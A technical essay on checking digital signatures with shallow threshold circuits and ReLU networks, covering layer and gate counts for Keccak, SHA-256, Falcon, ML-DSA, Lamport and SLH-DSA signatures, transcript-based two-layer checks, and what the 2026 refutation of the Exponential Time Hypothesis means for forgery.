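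Researchers disagreed at first about how serious the result was. Before the paper was out, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argued in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that structured LWE problems were no longer hard for quantum computers. In a later update, reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he wrote that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on the rank. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to attack real keys. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time.

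The case for unstructured lattices has become stronger. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and some of its other results support the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson had long wondered why the standards did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure.

Larger keys are less of a drawback in a circuit. A random matrix with the dimensions of Falcon's would take up 459 kilobytes instead of 897 bytes, but a circuit for Falcon already has a separate weight for each entry. An unstructured scheme may still need longer signatures and more rows, and NIST has not standardised one. CIRG recommends that NIST prioritise more varied designs. Until then, it advises users to choose the highest security level practical for them and to make schemes easy to replace. At the highest level, ML-DSA-87, the algebra needs the same number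 of layers as at ML-DSA-44 but about four times as many gates. Replacing a scheme is harder if its verification key is built into a network's weights.

FN-DSA has been waiting for publication as FIPS 206 for more than a year. In 2025, Perlner described the draft as basically written and awaiting approval. *So you want to deploy FN-DSA* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in May 2026, and in August Prest (2026) still called it a future standard in *Falcon without floating-point*. According to a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, publication is expected in late 2026 or early 2027. Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* that FN-DSA and Falcon are not compatible. A circuit built today to check Falcon signatures will therefore need changes to work with the final standard.

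## Hash functions: how many layers and gates they need

Hashing accounts for most of the depth of a typical signature check. For Falcon-512, the hash takes more than 400 layers in a straightforward circuit, while the check after hashing takes only six. Standard hash functions are deep because they scramble their input in many rounds, and each round depends on the result of the one before.

### When a check needs a hash

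The hash shortens the message and also keeps attackers from combining signatures or working back from a signature to a message. RSA and Falcon need this protection even if every message is short.

The signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert doesn't need to hash k-bit messages, because its security proof covers them without hashing. If all messages have k bits, the circuit can leave out the hash and check a signature in three layers.

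An application can also hash long messages before they reach the circuit. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* defines a version of ML-DSA in which the signer signs a digest. The circuit still has to run ML-DSA's own hashes, but on an input of fixed length. It also cannot check that the digest belongs to the right message, so the application has to compute the digest itself. For λ bits of security, the digest needs at least 2λ bits, because an attacker can find two messages with the same 2λ-bit digest in about 2^λ attempts.

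### One round of Keccak

SHAKE256 belongs to the SHA-3 family, which NIST standardised as an alternative to the older SHA-2 functions. All SHA-3 functions use the same permutation, Keccak, which scrambles a state of 1,600 bits in 24 rounds. The state is a 5 × 5 × 64 box of bits. Each round has five steps:

1. θ (theta) replaces each bit by the parity of 11 bits: the bit itself and two nearby columns of five.
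2. ρ (rho) shifts the bits along the long side of the box.
3. π (pi) rearranges the bits within each 5 × 5 slice.
4. χ (chi) combines each bit a with the next two bits in its row, b and c. It flips a if b is 0 and c is 1.
5. ι (iota) flips a few bits in fixed positions.

The second and third steps only move bits, so they change the wiring and need no gates. The last step only applies NOT to fixed bits, so it needs none either.

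The parity of 11 bits takes 11 gates, one for each count of 1s from 1 to 11. The next layer can use the result directly, as it can with any digit of a sum.

The next layer computes χ. A general method is to read a, b and c as the binary number 4a + 2b + c. The new bit changes when this number reaches 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so computing it takes five threshold gates. With the 11 gates for the parity, the total is 16 gates per bit and 25,600 per round.

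Better weights reduce the five tests to two. The new bit equals

[2a − b + c ≥ 1] − [2a − b + c ≥ 3],

as the table confirms for all eight cases.

| a, b, c | 2a − b + c | At least 1 | At least 3 | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
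| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each round takes two layers and 13 gates per bit. The whole permutation takes 48 layers, about 500,000 gates and 12 million wires, with no weight above 2.

A round can even fit into a single layer. The new bit depends only on s_a, s_b and s_c, the numbers of 1s among the bits whose parities are a, b and c. Each count is between 0 and 11, so the sum 144s_a + 12s_c + s_b has a different value for every combination of counts. As this sum goes from 0 to 1,727, the new bit changes 875 times, so 875 tests are enough to compute it.

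| Method | Layers per round | Gates per round | Layers in total | Gates in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests for χ | 2 | 25,600 | 48 | 614,400 |
| Two tests for χ | 2 | 20,800 | 48 | 499,200 |
| One combined sum | 1 | 1.4 million | 24 | 33.6 million |

The single-layer version needs nearly a trillion wires, because each gate reads 33 bits and each of those bits is a sum of 875 gate outputs. The counts below use the version with 499,200 gates.

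### Longer messages

SHAKE256 splits a message into blocks of 136 bytes. Starting from a state of all 0s, it combines each block in turn with the state by exclusive or (XOR), which flips a state bit wherever the block has a 1, and then runs the permutation on the result. The XOR needs no extra layers, since the parities in the next round can include the message bits. Padding takes at least one byte, so a message of up to 135 bytes needs one permutation.

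Depth grows in proportion to message length. A one-million-byte message takes 7,353 permutations in sequence, or about 353,000 layers.

Hashing in a tree is much shallower. The circuit can cut the message into 128-byte pieces, hash each piece to 32 bytes, and then repeatedly hash the results in groups of four, which again make 128 bytes. For the same message, this takes eight permutations in sequence, or 384 layers, but the total number of permutations rises by about 40%, to 10,421. The depth still grows with the logarithm of the message length, so it is not constant.

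NIST designed SHAKE256 to be compatible with a coding scheme for tree hashing. But the verifier must hash the same way as the signer, so its builder can't switch to tree hashing unless the signer does too.

### Hashing in Falcon-512 and ML-DSA-44

A Falcon verifier hashes a 40-byte salt followed by the message. A message of up to 95 bytes fits into one block with the salt, so one permutation reads both. Most of the permutations are needed to produce the output. Each yields 136 bytes, or 68 of the 16-bit numbers from which Falcon picks its 512 coefficients. The 700 numbers assumed in the earlier count would take 11 permutations. Nine permutations give 612 numbers, and the chance that fewer than 512 of them are usable is below one in 10¹⁶. If that happened, the circuit would reject a valid signature.

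In ML-DSA-44, the verifier first computes two hashes, which can run in parallel. One hashes the message to 64 bytes, and the other expands the 32-byte hash in the signature into the polynomial c. Each takes one permutation if the message has at most 69 bytes. After the algebra, the verifier hashes the 64-byte message hash together with the vector w₁. This vector has 1,024 entries of six bits each, or 768 bytes, so the input totals 832 bytes and takes seven permutations.

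| | Falcon-512 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations in sequence before the algebra | 9 | 1 |
| Permutations in sequence after the algebra | 0 | 7 |
| Layers for hashing | 432 | 384 |
| Gates for hashing | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Layers for algebra | 6 | 3, plus the swaps that build c |

Falcon's single hash takes more layers than the two hashes ML-DSA runs in sequence. In both schemes, hashing takes most of the layers but fewer gates than the algebra.

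RSA verification is shallower because the circuit computes the hash and the exponentiation in parallel. Hashing a short message with SHA3-256, which has the same block size as SHAKE256, takes 48 layers. The RSA circuit that uses four 16th powers for the standard exponent, 65537, also has 48 layers. The complete check has about 50 layers with either exponent 3 or 65537, so the larger exponent adds gates but hardly any depth.

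A Schnorr check has to hash the 2,048-bit number R along with the message before it can start multiplying. The hash takes at least two permutations, or 96 layers, in addition to the 20 layers for the product.

### SHA-256

SHA-256, from the SHA-2 family, is still the most common hash in RSA signatures. It keeps eight 32-bit words, a to h, and updates them in 64 rounds. Each round computes

T = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W,

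where K is a constant and W is a word derived from the message. The new e is d + T, and the new a is T + Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c). The other words move along by one place. All additions are modulo 2³².

In these formulas, each output bit of Σ₀ and Σ₁ is the parity of three bits, each output bit of Ch is a bit of either f or g, depending on a bit of e, and each output bit of Maj is the majority of three bits. One layer of 288 gates computes all four functions.

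The additions are harder because the new a is a sum of seven numbers, and a carry can travel through all 32 columns. The direct method for sums takes one layer with at most 13 tests per digit, but its weights go up to 2³¹. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent such sums exactly, though a 64-bit one can. With this method, each round takes two layers, so the 64 rounds take 128. One more layer adds the starting values, for a total of 129 layers and about 90,000 gates.

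With small weights, the circuit has to reduce the seven numbers to two, find where carries start, and work out how far they travel. A round then takes four layers, and the whole function takes a little over 256 layers and roughly 200,000 gates. The gate count leaves out gates that copy words forward for use in later rounds.

| | SHA3-256 | SHA-256, large weights | SHA-256, small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
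| Layers per block | 48 | 129 | About 260 |
| Gates per block | 500,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
| Longest message in one block | 135 bytes | 55 bytes | 55 bytes |

SHA-256 was designed for processors that add 32-bit words in a single step. Keccak has no additions, so it suits a shallow circuit better.

### A hash in two layers

The SIS problem gives a hash function with no rounds. The builder picks a random matrix A and hashes a bit vector x to Ax mod q. If two different messages have the same hash, their difference is a nonzero vector of −1s, 0s and 1s that A maps to zero mod q, which solves SIS for A. Finding such a collision is therefore at least as hard as solving SIS for A.

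With 512 rows, 12,288 message bits and q = 4,096, the digest has 6,144 bits, half the length of the message. Each entry of the digest is the remainder of a weighted sum, and the circuit can compute its binary digits in two layers. For the digit worth 2^j, reducing all weights modulo 2^(j+1) leaves at most two tests per message bit. The total is about 145 million gates. A longer message adds columns to A and gates to the circuit but does not increase the number of layers.

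This hash works well with the scheme by Cash and his co-authors, which needs a hash only to shorten the message. A forger would have to find a collision or break the scheme. The combined check takes five layers for messages of any fixed length, or four if it uses the digits of the digest as weighted sums. But the number of gates in the scheme grows with the length of its input, and the 6,144-bit digest is 24 times as long as the 256-bit messages in the earlier count, so the check would need about 40 billion gates.

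### Why a linear hash breaks Falcon's design

In Falcon and the scheme it comes from, a signature is a short vector s with As = H(m) mod q. Quarkslab notes that the designers chose this framework because of its security proofs, which treat H as a random oracle. Suppose a builder wants to save layers and replaces H with a linear hash, H(m) = Bm mod q. If s₁ is a signature on m₁ and s₂ is one on m₂, then

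A(s₁ + s₂) = B(m₁ + m₂) mod q.

The sum of the two signatures is a signature on the sum of the messages if it is still short enough to pass verification.

For example, let q = 8, A = (3 6 1 5) and B = (4 6). The message (1, 0) has hash 4, and (1, 0, 1, 0) is a valid signature because 3 + 1 = 4. The message (0, 1) has hash 6, and (0, 1, 0, 0) is a valid signature. An attacker who has seen both signatures can add them to get (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, or 2 modulo 8. The hash of (1, 1) is 4 + 6 = 10, which is also 2 modulo 8, so the attacker has signed a message that the signer never saw.

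Adding a constant vector to the hash doesn't fix this. The constant cancels out in m₁ + m₂ − m₃, so an attacker with three signatures can compute s₁ + s₂ − s₃.

Falcon's length limit would stop most of these forgeries. The squares of the coefficients in a Falcon-512 signature add up to about 28 million on average, and the limit is 34 million. When two signatures are added together, the squares of the resulting coefficients add up to about 56 million. But a message and salt of all 0s would hash to 0, so a signature of all 0s would pass. The security proof would also fail, because it relies on choosing the hash values freely, and a fixed matrix determines all of them.

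### Functions that read only a few bits

Theorists have studied how simple a secure hash function can be, as well as one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and need not shorten their input. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2016) call a function d-local if each output bit depends on at most d input bits. If d is constant, the function is in NC0.

No 2-local function is one-way. Each output bit gives a condition on two input bits, and finding an input that meets all the conditions is a 2-SAT problem, which has a fast algorithm. With three bits per condition, the problem becomes 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

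Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2006), in *Cryptography in NC0*, gave strong evidence that one-way functions exist in NC0. Their method replaces each output of a more complex function with several simple outputs that together reveal the same information. For example, the parity of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ depends on four bits. With three random bits r₁, r₂ and r₃, a circuit can output these four values instead, where ⊕ stands for XOR:

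x₁ ⊕ r₁, r₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ r₂, r₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ r₃, r₃ ⊕ x₄.

Each value depends on at most three bits. Combining all four values cancels the random bits and leaves the parity. The values reveal nothing else, because every set of four bits with the right parity is equally likely.

The same idea works for a large class of functions, with the random bits becoming part of the input. An attacker who could invert the new function could also invert the original at some output y, by generating random simple outputs that encode y and inverting the new function on them. So if the original function is one-way, the new one is too. We must assume that this class contains a one-way function, which would follow, for example, from the hardness of factoring or of lattice problems. According to Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, in *Cryptography with Constant Input Locality*, functions with such simple outputs can implement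 most basic cryptographic tools under standard assumptions.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 weakens these functions somewhat. Inverting an NC0 function is a satisfiability problem, and if the number of output bits is proportional to the number of input bits, the new 3-SAT algorithms solve it in less than exponential time. These functions could still be one-way, since that only requires resisting polynomial-time attacks, but a builder might need longer inputs.

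Another measure of simplicity is the degree of a function's outputs when written as polynomials modulo 2. Applebaum, Haramaty-Krasne and colleagues (2017), in *Low-Complexity Cryptographic Hash Functions*, studied hash functions of low degree. Linear functions, with degree 1, are useless for this purpose, because anyone can find collisions by elimination. (The SIS hash is linear modulo q, but it allows only bits as inputs, which elimination cannot guarantee.)

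Random functions of degree 2 also have collisions that are easy to find. The attacker picks any difference δ and looks for an x with f(x + δ) = f(x). Subtracting the two sides cancels all the products of unknowns. For example,

(x₁ + δ₁)(x₂ + δ₂) − x₁x₂ = δ₂x₁ + δ₁x₂ + δ₁δ₂,

which is linear in x₁ and x₂. A hash has fewer outputs than inputs, so there are fewer equations than unknowns and elimination will usually find a solution.

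This attack works only if the attacker can choose x. If somebody else picks x at random and the attacker has to find a second input with the same hash, random functions of degree 2 are secure, assuming that random systems of quadratic equations modulo 2 are hard to solve. Applebaum and colleagues leave open whether some special function of degree 2 resists collisions even when the attacker chooses both inputs. Degree 3 is enough for this under the further assumption that short codewords are hard to find in certain error-correcting codes. Haramaty (2016) described such a function, which shortens its input by a constant factor.

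### Lamport signatures

A signature scheme can also use only one-way functions. In Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme, the signer picks two random values for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1. The verification key lists the images of these values under a one-way function f. To sign, the signer reveals the value matching each bit of the message. The verifier applies f to each revealed value and compares the results with the key.

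Forging Lamport signatures is hard if inverting f is hard, because a program that forges them on k-bit messages can be used to invert f. To invert f at some output y, someone makes a public key as usual but puts y in one of its 2k places, chosen at random. The program may be given one signature and then has to sign a different message, which needs at least one value that the signer has not revealed. With probability at least 1/(2k), that value is an input that f maps to y.

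Each key can safely sign only one message. Signing both 00 and 11, for example, makes all four values public, so anyone can then sign 01 and 10.

The k evaluations of f are independent, so they can run in parallel. For a 256-bit message with SHA3-256 as f, they take 48 layers and about 128 million gates. The comparison takes two more layers. In the first layer, each message bit has two gates, one to test for a match with the stored value for 0 and one for the stored value for 1. Each gate also takes the message bit as input, so it can pass only if the bit has the corresponding value. In the second, an output gate tests whether all 256 bits have a match.

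### A check without threshold gates

If f is in NC0, AND, OR and NOT gates can check a Lamport signature in two layers. Each output bit of f depends on at most d input bits, for some constant d, so whether it matches the key depends on those d bits of the signature and one bit of the message. For every wrong pattern of these d + 1 bits, the circuit has an OR gate that outputs 0 on that pattern and 1 on all others. A single AND gate tests whether all the OR gates output 1.

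Each output bit has at most 2^(d+1) wrong patterns, and d is constant, so the circuit's size is polynomial. For messages of a fixed length, the check is therefore in AC0. With d = 4, 256-bit messages and 10,000 output bits, the check needs at most 82 million OR gates. The 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has standardised a function of this kind.

The circuit can support more signatures without more layers if the signer makes T separate keys and includes the key's index with each signature. The circuit has a set of OR gates for each key, and each OR gate also outputs 1 if the index is for a different key. This multiplies the number of gates by T, so it is practical only for a small number of signatures.

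### Merkle trees and SLH-DSA

Ralph Merkle solved this by combining many one-time keys into a single short one. The signer hashes each one-time key, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. This value, the root, is the verification key. Each signature contains a one-time signature, the rest of the one-time key, and the neighbouring value at every level of the tree. The verifier uses these to compute the root.

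The hashes up the tree must be computed in sequence, because each takes the previous result as input. A tree for about a million Lamport keys has 20 levels, and each level takes one SHA3-256 permutation. Checking the one-time signature takes one more permutation, and hashing the one-time key in groups of four takes five. These 26 sequential permutations take 1,248 layers in total.

A circuit with a fixed key can skip the top of the tree. If the builder stores all 1,024 values ten levels below the root, the verifier can stop there and compare its computed value with the stored one, which saves 480 layers. The stored values take up only 32 kilobytes.

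The signer must never use a one-time key twice, so must track which keys are left. SLH-DSA has so many keys that the signer can pick one without keeping a record. It comes from SPHINCS+ (Federal Register, 2024). NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* approves it for federal agencies alongside ML-DSA and the older schemes. Its security depends only on the hash function, so attacks on lattices or factoring don't affect it.

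SLH-DSA replaces Lamport's pairs of values with chains, which make signatures shorter. To sign a number from 0 to 15, the signer hashes a secret value that many times and reveals the result. The verifier continues hashing until the total is 15 hashes and compares the end of the chain with the key. An attacker could continue the chain to sign a larger number, so the signer also signs a checksum that decreases when any of the numbers increases.

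The version SLH-DSA-SHAKE-128s has seven layers of trees, in which each tree signs the root of a tree below it. For a short message, the longest sequence of permutations is as follows:

| Step | Permutations in sequence |
|---|---|
| Hash the message | 1 |
| Check the signature on the message hash | 16 |
| In each of the seven layers, follow the chains | 15 |
| In each layer, combine the ends of the chains | 5 |
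| In each layer, go up the tree | 9 |
| Total | 220 |

That makes about 10,560 circuit layers, not counting the gates that decide where each chain starts. A software verifier computes only the part of each chain it needs, but a circuit has to be deep enough for the longest case. SLH-DSA-SHAKE-128f, the version designed for faster signing, has 22 layers of smaller trees. Verifying its signatures takes 519 permutations in sequence, or almost 25,000 circuit layers.

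## Longer signatures that need fewer layers to check

A circuit needs many layers when each step depends on the result of the one before. If the signature includes all the intermediate results, called the computation transcript, the circuit can test every step at the same time. The signer produces the transcript by running the ordinary check and recording each value. The transcript contains nothing secret, so anyone with the verification key, the message and the original signature can produce it too.

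### Testing every step at once

The ordinary check can be written as a circuit of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The transcript has one bit for each gate, giving that gate's output. For a gate with inputs a and b and transcript bit c, the sum a + b + 2c is 2 or 3 if c is right, and 0, 1 or 4 if c is wrong. Two threshold gates can test whether the sum is 2 or 3, and a single output gate tests whether every bit of the transcript has passed.

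For example, four NAND gates can test whether two bits x and y differ. The table shows the correct transcript for x = 1 and y = 0, and a false transcript for x = 1 and y = 1 that gives the last output as 1 in an attempt to get those inputs accepted.

| Gate | Inputs | Output for 1, 0 | a + b + 2c | Claimed output for 1, 1 | a + b + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | x, y | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| g₂ | x, g₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
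| g₃ | y, g₁ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| g₄ | g₂, g₃ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The second transcript fails at g₄. Changing g₂ to 0 would repair that sum but make the one for g₂ wrong.

The test for a NAND gate is equivalent to three clauses: at least one of a and c is 1, at least one of b and c is 1, and at least one of a, b and c is 0. Each clause is an OR of at most three bits or negated bits, so the whole check is an AND of ORs and lies in AC0. Stephen Cook used the same idea in 1971 to prove that satisfiability is NP-complete.

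The method also works if the ordinary check consists of threshold gates. If the transcript gives a gate's output y as 1, the gate's weighted sum must reach the threshold, and if it gives y as 0, the sum must fall short. A separate new gate tests each condition. A large weight on y switches off the test that doesn't apply. A check with s gates, whatever its depth, becomes a two-layer circuit with at most 2s + 1 gates and s extra input bits.

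A single layer cannot securely verify signatures. If the check were one threshold gate, an attacker could forge a signature by setting each bit to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 otherwise. This maximizes the weighted sum, so the gate accepts the forgery if it accepts any signature on that message.

### Why the long form is as hard to forge

Anyone with a program that forges long signatures can use it to forge ordinary ones. They run the program, and whenever it requests a long signature on a message m, they get an ordinary signature σ on m from the signer, compute the transcript themselves, and give the program both. The program receives exactly what it would receive in an attack on the long scheme. When it outputs a forgery on a new message, deleting the transcript leaves an ordinary forgery on that message.

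Removing the transcript from a forged long signature leaves a valid ordinary signature. The first gates of the ordinary check read only the message, the signature and constants, so the tests ensure that the transcript records their outputs correctly. The next gates then have correct inputs, so their outputs must be correct too, and so on up to the last gate. The long check requires that gate's output to be 1, so the ordinary check accepts. The ordinary forgery therefore succeeds with the same probability as the long one, and the only extra work is computing transcripts, which is fast. This means that the long scheme is unforgeable if the ordinary scheme is.

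### Sending only some of the steps

A full transcript of the 240-layer RSA circuit would have about a billion bits, one for each gate. Usually the signer can send a few well-chosen values instead, and the circuit computes the small steps between them.

The smallest addition is w, the inverse of s, which a DSA signer can supply in 256 bits. The verifier uses s only to compute w, so the signer can send w in place of s and keep the signature the same length. The circuit must reject w = 0, which would make both exponents 0 and let r = 1 pass for every message.

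In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used stored powers to show that some simple functions, which decrypt RSA messages, are hard to learn from examples. Raising a ciphertext z to a long secret exponent takes too many layers for a constant-depth circuit, so each example also includes z², z⁴, z⁸ and so on, modulo N. The circuit then only has to multiply the powers that the exponent selects. Anyone can compute these powers from z, so including them doesn't help an attacker. Learning constant-depth threshold circuits is therefore hard if breaking RSA is hard. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the powers take up about 4.2 million bits.

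Kearns and Valiant's circuits can use the powers without testing them, because whoever prepares the examples computes them honestly. In a signature check, the attacker supplies the powers, so the circuit has to test them. Otherwise, an attacker could send σ = 1, claim that σ^65,536 equals the digest, and pass.

For RSA with exponent 65537, the signer sends the 16 intermediate squares and the quotient from each of the 17 reductions modulo N. That is 33 numbers of 2,048 bits, or 67,584 bits, and about 70,000 with the signature itself. In the earlier example with N = 33 and exponent 3, the signature 16 on the message 4 would come with the numbers 25, 7 and 12, and the verifier would test two equations:

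16² = 7 × 33 + 25 and 25 × 16 = 12 × 33 + 4.

The circuit doesn't have to compute either side in binary. It can test each equation modulo about 420 small primes, the largest around 2,900. If the two sides differed, the difference would be smaller than the product of these primes, so at least one prime would not divide it. The test takes four layers:

1. Find the remainder of every number modulo each prime.
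2. Look up the squares of these remainders. The last multiplication also reduces to squares, because 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)².
3. Test whether the two sides of each equation have the same remainder.
4. Test whether every equation has passed for every prime.

This needs about 40 million gates with small weights, if wires can skip layers. The equations can sometimes hold when a square is N too large and its quotient is one too small. The security proof still works, because such a square has the right remainder modulo N, so the ordinary signature is valid.

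For a hash, the natural values to send are the states after each round, which take up 24 × 1,600 = 38,400 bits for one Keccak permutation. Each new bit z depends on three parities a, b and c. The sum 2a − b + c + 2z is −1, 0, 3 or 4 if z is right and 1, 2 or 5 if it is wrong, and three gates can distinguish the two cases. One layer computes the parities, a second tests the bits and a third combines the results, with about 540,000 gates in total. If the signer also sends the parities, the transcript doubles to 76,800 bits and the check takes two layers.

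| Values sent | Extra input bits | Layers without them | Layers with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse in DSA | 256, or none if w replaces s | About 500 | None for the inverse |
| Squares and quotients, RSA with exponent 65537 | 67,584 | 48 to 240 | 4 |
| Round states, one Keccak permutation | 38,400 | 48 | 3 |
| Round states and parities, one Keccak permutation | 76,800 | 48 | 2 |

A complete RSA check on a short message can test the hash and the exponentiation in parallel, because the digest is already part of the input. This takes four layers instead of about 50, but the signature grows from 256 bytes to about 13.5 kilobytes. A Falcon-512 check takes six layers instead of 438, and its nine permutations lengthen the signature from 666 bytes to about 44 kilobytes.

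### Input length takes the place of depth

Every signature scheme therefore has a version that takes two layers to check. Hajnal and colleagues proved that two layers of small-weight gates cannot multiply integers efficiently, but here the circuit only has to confirm a multiplication that someone else has done. The obstacles are now the number of input bits and the width (the number of gates in a layer).

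The transcript's length depends on the total computation in the check, and doing more of it in parallel doesn't make the transcript shorter. Hashing a one-million-byte message with SHAKE256 takes 7,353 permutations, whose round states total 282 million bits, 35 times the length of the message. Tree hashing makes the ordinary circuit far shallower, but it uses more permutations and so makes the transcript longer. A circuit for SLH-DSA-SHAKE-128s needs room for up to about 4,000 permutations, most of them in chains that run in parallel. Their round states total about 150 million bits, compared with 63,000 bits for the signature.

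The signer can also send the Keccak state only once every r rounds. The check then takes 2r + 1 layers, and the transcript has 38,400/r bits. With r = 4, that is nine layers and 9,600 bits.

### Forgery as a 3-SAT problem

The clauses appear to give attackers a new opening. To forge a signature on a chosen message, an attacker has to find signature and transcript bits that satisfy every clause, which is a 3-SAT problem because no clause has more than three bits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. The notation 2^o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of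 n.

But the attacker could write the same clauses for the ordinary check, since the transcript involves no secrets. A 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to forge long signatures would therefore also forge ordinary ones. The refutation could threaten signatures in general, but it isn't a reason to avoid transcripts.

It also does not break signatures in general, because n counts the steps of the check and is usually far larger than the number of signature bits. With schoolbook multiplication, the transcript of an RSA check grows roughly as the square of the key length k, so an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps may take far more than the 2^k needed to try every possible signature. To beat guessing, the exponent would have to grow more slowly than the square root of n. Lance Fortnow similarly notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing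 new for Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, since translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

According to Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, times a polynomial factor. Writing one Keccak permutation as 3-SAT takes about 154,000 variables. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be about 152,000, compared with 154,000 for trying every assignment. An attacker can invert the hash of a 256-bit value by trying at most 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

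Shiva Kintali's simplified proof appears to give a stronger result. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) reports that, for any fixed ε above 0, the proof gives an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial in the size of the formula. With ε = 1/1,200, the exponential part for one Keccak permutation would be only 2¹²⁸. But the polynomial's constant and power both depend on ε, and they can be enormous when ε is small.

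In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any time. The version with the best running time only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a transcript that long. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found another proof, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as simpler. Szeider's figure doesn't cover their algorithm, and a later algorithm could start saving time on much smaller inputs.

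A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every signature scheme, but the new algorithms are far from polynomial and P versus NP is still open. An algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, would find signatures for every scheme in less than exponential time, so keys would have to become much longer. Fortnow writes that OpenAI's result doesn't come close to this speed.

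An attack could also exploit the particular clauses of one scheme, for example by factoring an RSA modulus instead of running a general 3-SAT algorithm. The refutation matters most for schemes whose checks have few steps per signature bit, such as Lamport signatures with a one-way function in NC0.

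## Turning threshold gates into network layers

The output of a threshold gate jumps from 0 to 1 when its sum reaches the threshold. Few neural networks use neurons with such a jump, because training makes small changes to the weights, which usually have no effect on the gate's output. A common alternative is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can replace any threshold gate with whole-number weights, so each circuit in the earlier sections can become a network with the same number of layers and at most twice as many neurons as the circuit has gates.

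### Two ReLUs for each gate

If a gate's weights and threshold are whole numbers and its inputs are bits, its sum s is also a whole number, and

[s ≥ t] = ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t).

Below the threshold, both terms are 0. At or above it, the first term is 1 larger than the second. The table shows this for t = 3.

| s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
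| ReLU(s − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next layer's weights can perform the subtraction, so it doesn't need a separate layer. If a gate in the next layer multiplied this gate's output by w, the two neurons that replace that gate each multiply the first ReLU's output by w and the second's by −w. The number of wires between two layers can grow fourfold, because both layers have twice as many neurons as they had gates.

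Many gates need fewer than two new neurons. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share a neuron, since [s ≥ 2] and [s ≥ 3] both use ReLU(s − 2). In an AND gate the sum never exceeds the threshold, so the second ReLU is always 0 and unnecessary. An OR gate also takes one neuron, because it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The two-layer check of a full transcript is an AND of ORs, so it needs only one neuron per gate. Each neuron in the first layer outputs 1 if its clause fails, and the last neuron computes ReLU(1 − f), where f is the number of failures.

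### Corner functions

Shamir, in the slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, describes another way to build logic from ReLUs. The slides present joint work with Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) on putting cryptographic functions into neural networks. If the possible inputs are the corners of a cube, a corner function is 1 at one corner and 0 at all the others. For example,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

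is 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven. Any function of a few bits is a sum of corner functions, one for each input that the function accepts. XOR accepts two inputs, so it takes two neurons:

x₁ ⊕ x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Shamir applies this to AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a secret key. Its main component is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces eight bits with eight others. Each output bit is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 inputs, so it takes 128 neurons, and the whole S-box takes 1,024 in one layer. Connecting each corner neuron to all the output bits that are 1 for its input reduces the total to 255, since the one input that the S-box maps to all 0s requires no neuron.

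Both methods give correct results only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

### The parity in Keccak

The first step of a Keccak round replaces each bit by the parity of 11 bits. Half of the 2,048 possible inputs have odd parity, so corner functions need 1,024 neurons for each parity. The threshold circuit has 11 tests on the number of 1s, s, which would become 22 neurons at two per gate. But the thresholds are all neighbours, and sharing reduces the number to 11:

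ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − … + 2ReLU(s − 10).

As s increases, this expression alternates between 0 and 1.

| Method | Layers | Neurons per parity |
|---|---|---|
| Corner functions | 1 | 1,024 |
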